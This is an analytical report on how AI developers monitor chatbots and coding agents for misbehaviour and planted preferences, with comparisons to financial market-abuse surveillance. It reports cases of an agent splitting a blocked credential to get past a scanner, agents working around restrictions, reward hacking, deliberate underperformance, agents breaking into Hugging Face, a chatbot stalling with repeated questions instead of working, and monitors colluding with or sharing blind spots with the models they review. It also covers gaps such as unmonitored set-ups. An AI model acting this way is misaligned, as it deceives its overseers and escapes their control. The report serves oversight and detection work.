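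Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In one of them, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT, without asking what the user meant, supplied code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. In another, ChatGPT spent eight consecutive turns asking whether to continue instead of doing the task, a problem that a reviewer checking the messages one at a time would have missed.

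Nobody told the judges how OpenAI's models differ, but their results matched differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5 having a less friendly tone than GPT-4o. This is some evidence that the method can find problems nobody has named in advance. Newer models were better judges than older ones on Sheahan's test set, but bad cases were more common there than in real use, so a judge's precision would be lower on ordinary conversations.

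If the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would account for only about 10% of all violations, and most violations would still be in conversations where the mood had not worsened.

The method would probably miss a planted preference that leaves users content. Someone who asks for advice on a family car and gets a confident recommendation is likely to be pleased. If the car turns out to be a poor choice, the buyer may find out months later and never blame the chatbot. Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where the mood had worsened. The method could still catch a model that annoyed people by mentioning the same brand too often, or a subtle preference in a conversation that went badly for some other reason.

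Adding a random sample of contented conversations would help only a little, because a single recommendation of a carmaker looks innocent on its own.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI also monitors its staff's use of coding agents, which are models that write and run programs with little supervision. In March 2026 it said its monitor covered 99.9% of this traffic. The monitor, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's visible reasoning. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

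IT Brief UK reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many serious cases the monitor would catch. If there were 20 million runs and the monitor would have caught every serious case, OpenAI could be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 6.7 million was serious. If it would have caught only one serious case in ten, the limit would be one in 670,000. If the monitor could not recognise a certain kind of scheming, OpenAI could conclude nothing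 about how often that kind occurred.

As one check on the detection rate, OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently. A similar comparison would have exposed the faulty insider-dealing alert at the FCA's Firm B. But employees mostly notice conspicuous behaviour. One commenter on OpenAI's announcement asked how the monitor would handle attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect the planning in the model's reasoning. He added that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was a high priority.

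The monitor did not cover 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups. In 20 million runs, that would leave about 20,000 unmonitored, and these would not be a random sample. An insider who wanted to use an agent to prepare tampered training data could choose such a set-up.

Most of the misbehaviour the monitor found came from agents trying too hard to finish a task, for instance by working around a restriction. A secretly loyal agent might break no rule. From a list of acceptable suppliers, it could choose the one its beneficiary owns, and a monitor looking for broken restrictions would not flag the choice.

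### Whole runs and several layers

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes early staff use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. Existing controls mostly approved or blocked single actions. In one case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them later, and no single step looked forbidden. Traders can similarly stay below an alert threshold by dividing an order among several accounts.

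OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. OpenAI did not give a false-positive rate from before or after the tuning.

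Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies, praised OpenAI for pausing the model but objected that the monitor catches bad attempts without removing what causes the model to make them. He also saw no explanation of how OpenAI would catch behaviour it did not anticipate. The replay used only known failures, so it can't show whether OpenAI would catch such behaviour.

By October, OpenAI had several layers of monitoring, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists in order: probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews the first one's work, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a human response. The company tests the layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current traffic. However, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that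 outside reviewers found gaps in the company's internal monitoring. Transformer also reports that models' visible reasoning, which much of the monitoring depends on, is becoming a weaker signal.

OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. The flag count alone doesn't show which, just as a fall in STORs can mean less market abuse or worse detection.

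Anthropic reviews its staff's use of its models after the fact and blocks some actions as they happen. Its *Risk Report* (2026) separately considers deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include many secret loyalties, and concludes that the risk is low.

### What AI review costs

Anthropic has found a way to do the first review of conversations with the public using very little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation after each of its responses. Claude reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should look at it. Because the model has already processed the conversation and the results are still in memory, the assessment requires only a few extra words of output.

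On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates do not account for harmful conversations that both systems missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. However, self-assessment checks only for misuse by users, not whether the model misleads them.

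A cheap first review makes it affordable to check every conversation. The table uses invented prices and the earlier hypothetical chatbot, which has 10 million conversations a day, ten of them affected by a planted preference. The first reviewer flags seven of the affected conversations and 10,000 unaffected ones. The second reviewer, a slower AI model, flags 90% of the affected conversations it receives and clears 99% of the unaffected ones.

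| Stage | Conversations read per day | Cost of each | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI review | 10,000,000 | £0.001 | £10,000 |
| Second AI review | 10,007 | £0.10 | £1,000 |
| Human review | 106 | £20 | £2,100 |

The total is about £13,000 a day. Having people read all 10,007 flagged conversations would cost £200,000 for that stage alone. People would find about six real cases in the 106 conversations they read, compared with seven in all 10,007.

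The saving depends on the second AI model not repeating the first one's mistakes. If it wrongly confirmed half of the false flags instead of 1%, people would have to read about 5,000 conversations a day, at a cost of £100,000.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five current models on this kind of review, using records of AI agents' work that people had already labelled for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task. They also caught about 80% of the cases in which an agent deliberately underperformed, although researchers had typically produced those by instructing a model to sabotage its work.

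OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That 40% precision is higher than most trading surveillance teams achieve, but misbehaviour was fairly common in these records. If only one run in 1,000 were bad, a reviewer that caught 98% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 5% of good ones would raise 51 false alarms for each catch.

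Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Suppose that this reviewer flags 8% of all runs. The share that is really bad is then

(8% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) = 3.2%

The estimate doesn't require anyone to work out which flags are correct. But it falls to 2.2% if the true false-positive rate is 6% instead of 5%. If a preference affects only one conversation in a million, even a tiny error in the false-positive rate would be larger than the frequency being estimated.

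A full investigation remains expensive. In August 2026, METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to analyse the evidence, or about $300 per transcript, not counting people's time.

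METR also warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which is a serious weakness in a reviewer that has to judge intent. To show that somebody planted a preference, an investigator also needs evidence from outside the conversations, such as records of who changed the training data, when, and who approved it. AI can help search those records, but someone who knows how the company trains its models has to decide whether an odd change was sabotage, a mistake or ordinary work.

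### When the monitor shares the model's flaw

If a developer uses its newest model to monitor that same model, a scheming model may not report itself. Critics raised this problem with OpenAI after the March announcement. A researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that it was a concern and said OpenAI needed to watch for collusion. But he thought it made sense on balance to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because the misbehaviour seen so far came from an obsession with completing tasks. He added that OpenAI checked every run several times with different monitors, including older models.

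Older models are a reasonable safeguard against a flaw introduced by the latest training. They protect less against a preference learned from public text or from data the company has reused for years, since they may have learned it too. They are also weaker judges. Sheahan thinks OpenAI's o1, released about a year before her study, was not capable enough for her kind of review.

A monitor can miss a planted preference even when it reports its judgment accurately. If training has taught both the monitor and the model it reviews that a certain carmaker is the best, the monitor will judge a glowing recommendation of that carmaker to be good advice. Self-assessment is especially vulnerable to this because the same model writes the answer and judges it. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as one layer among several.

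Two monitors that each miss 20% of slanted conversations will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but the full 20% if they have the same blind spot, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. A developer can find out which case is closer by counting how many artificially slanted conversations get past both. It can also use a monitor from another company, which is less likely to share a preference that somebody planted in-house. Hall and Thompson are beginning to study whether models judge others from the same company too leniently.

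### Who receives a report

A British trading firm that reasonably suspects market abuse has to send a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), an independent regulator with legal powers to investigate. Most reports about AI models go first to the company that made the model.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for disclosing its models' misbehaviour, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, typically those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can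 appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI also has a general policy for employees' concerns, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. A planted preference could be either, because improper access to systems is misconduct and a model that gives biased answers is a safety concern. A misconduct report can lead to an investigation with interviews and documents, after a check that the investigators have no conflict of interest. Under the policy, the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation, because its purpose is to make sure that the right people have enough information to decide. An employee who notices strange favouritism but does not know who caused it would naturally report a safety concern, and so might get the weaker process.

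| Route | Who receives the report | Who can act on it | If an executive is the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOR | The FCA | The FCA, using legal powers | The firm must report without tipping off the suspect |
| OpenAI misalignment case | Safety and alignment teams | OpenAI, which decides what to publish | Appeals go to senior leadership |
| OpenAI safety concern | Compliance, with subject experts | Senior leadership or a board committee | Compliance can go to the board's safety committee |
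| OpenAI misconduct report | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or an anonymous line | An investigator, with the relevant manager | The company may notify its Audit Committee |

None of the three OpenAI routes requires the company to tell an outsider when the suspect is an executive. The policy does allow employees to go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI first, and it mentions the California Attorney General's hotline. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that it is unclear whether the experts who review safety concerns come from inside or outside OpenAI. Anthropic publishes a separate policy alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This policy covers reports that Anthropic has broken its own safety rules and protection for the people who make them.

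Telling the wrong person can also ruin an investigation. OpenAI's whole-run monitor alerts the user whose session it has paused, which is sensible if the agent is misbehaving but not if the user is tampering with a model. Publishing a case within six business days could warn a beneficiary before investigators have secured the evidence. OpenAI allows itself to delay publication for security or legal reasons, and a suspected planted preference would be a good reason to do so.

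Some alerts never reach the developer's reviewers. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a service in which Claude's business customers keep covered conversations in their own storage, receive the alerts and investigate them internally. This protects privacy and suits cases where a customer's employee misuses the model. But if the model itself favoured someone, each customer would see only a few odd answers, and nobody could combine the evidence across customers.

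### Outside evaluators and legal duties

AI companies have recently begun letting outsiders work inside them. To review OpenAI's monitoring, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks with access to the company's code and the monitor's instructions. They interviewed about a dozen staff and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

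An embedded evaluator could be a good person to approach with suspicions about an executive, since the executive does not control the evaluator's career. Unlike the FCA, though, the evaluator depends on the company for access and can't fine it or compel anyone to answer questions.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to certain kinds of harm, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident in which a model discriminated against a minority might qualify, but one in which it recommended a particular carmaker probably would not.

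California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as a critical safety incident only if they result in death or injury. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on these risks. Officers and directors receive a summary of the reports every quarter, but the company does not have to send it to anyone whom a report accuses.

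Both laws therefore set a much higher threshold for reporting than the STOR rules, which cover attempted manipulation and require only reasonable suspicion. A developer that found strong evidence of a secret loyalty before it had hurt anyone might have no duty to report it under either law.

### An alert for unexplained favouring

Suppose a developer wants to check every week whether its chatbot has begun to favour any of 2,000 named companies, politicians and states. The numbers in this design are invented to show how its parts fit together.

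The developer first sorts the names into 200 groups of ten similar ones, such as ten large carmakers. For each name, it draws 400 of the week's conversations in which a user asked a question that mentioning the name could have helped to answer. It uses only conversations that users have allowed it to analyse. It then gives the same questions, system prompts and search results to a reference model, an earlier version that has passed an audit. For each question, an AI grader from another company decides which model's answer is more favourable to the name, or declares a tie, without being told which model wrote which.

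Let a be the number of conversations in which the current model's answer is more favourable, and b the number in which the reference model's is. The statistic has two steps:

shift = (a − b) / 400

excess shift = shift for this name − average shift for the other nine names in its group

Subtracting the group average removes changes that affect every name alike, such as greater enthusiasm for cars in general after a model update.

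If 120 of the 400 comparisons are not ties and nothing has changed, a and b should each be about 60. Their difference has a standard deviation of √120, or about 11 conversations, which is 2.7 percentage points. The group average adds a little uncertainty, so the excess shift has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points.

In one week, the current model is more favourable to one carmaker in 84 conversations, and the reference model is more favourable in 36. The shift is 48 out of 400 conversations, or 12 points. The average shift for the other nine carmakers is 1 point, so the excess is 11 points, or 3.8 standard deviations. Whether that triggers an alert depends on the threshold.

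| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alerts per week among 2,000 names | Excess shift with an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12.4 | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 2.7 | 8.7 points |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 10.1 points |
| 4 | 0.06 | 11.6 points |

A threshold of 3 would suit a small team, since it produces about 2.7 false alerts a week, or 140 a year. This assumes that the results vary only as much as independent conversations would. If they vary 30% more, the same threshold produces about 21 false alerts a week. The developer should therefore test the alert on a few months of old data before choosing the threshold.

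An excess shift of 5 points would trigger the weekly alert about 10% of the time. Combining four weeks of data halves the standard deviation and raises that chance to about 68%. Running this second alert once every four weeks adds fewer than one false alert a week on average.

The weekly test needs 800,000 comparisons. At a penny each, that would cost £8,000 a week, and the analysts who review the alerts might cost about as much.

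When an alert goes off, the case moves through these steps:

1. **Repeat the test automatically.** The system draws new conversations for the name and its group, uses a different grader, and keeps the case open only if the excess is at least two standard deviations. An alert caused by chance has about a 2% chance of passing, so only about three a year survive. The carmaker's 11-point shift would pass about 96% of the time if it is real.
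2. **Look for an innocent explanation.** Within two working days, an analyst checks recent news, the log of authorised changes and any new training data. The carmaker may have launched a good car that the reference model has never heard of. The analyst also runs a matched test with a rival carmaker's name.
3. **Secure the evidence.** If nothing explains the shift, the case goes to a few people in security who did not train the model. They preserve the weights, the training data and the records of who had access before they question anyone or tell the team responsible.
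4. **Tell an outsider.** An embedded evaluator and a designated board member receive the file at the same time as the security team. The system sends it automatically, so an executive who is a suspect can't stop it.
5. **Limit the harm.** The security team can recommend returning to the reference model while the investigation continues. The board member decides if the usual decision-maker is a suspect. The company informs the authorities and customers once doing so would no longer put the evidence at risk, or earlier if people are in danger.

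If ordinary causes produce five real shifts a week, the team would get about eight alerts a week, and about five would remain after the repeat test. Analysts might explain nearly all of these and send one case a month to the security team. They should also write up the closed cases they came closest to escalating, as some trading firms do with near misses, so that the outside evaluator can check whether they are dismissing too many.

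The search for an innocent explanation is the step most open to abuse, because an analyst can nearly always find some recent news about a large company. Before looking at the news, the analyst could write down what else should be true if a proposed explanation is right. For example, if a good new car caused the shift, the model should praise that car and not the carmaker's older ones.

Like any comparison with an earlier version, this alert can't detect a preference that version already had. It is also poor at detecting narrow preferences. If the model favours the carmaker in only one relevant conversation in 100, the average shifts by at most one point. For an even chance of detecting that shift in a week, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations for each name instead of 400.
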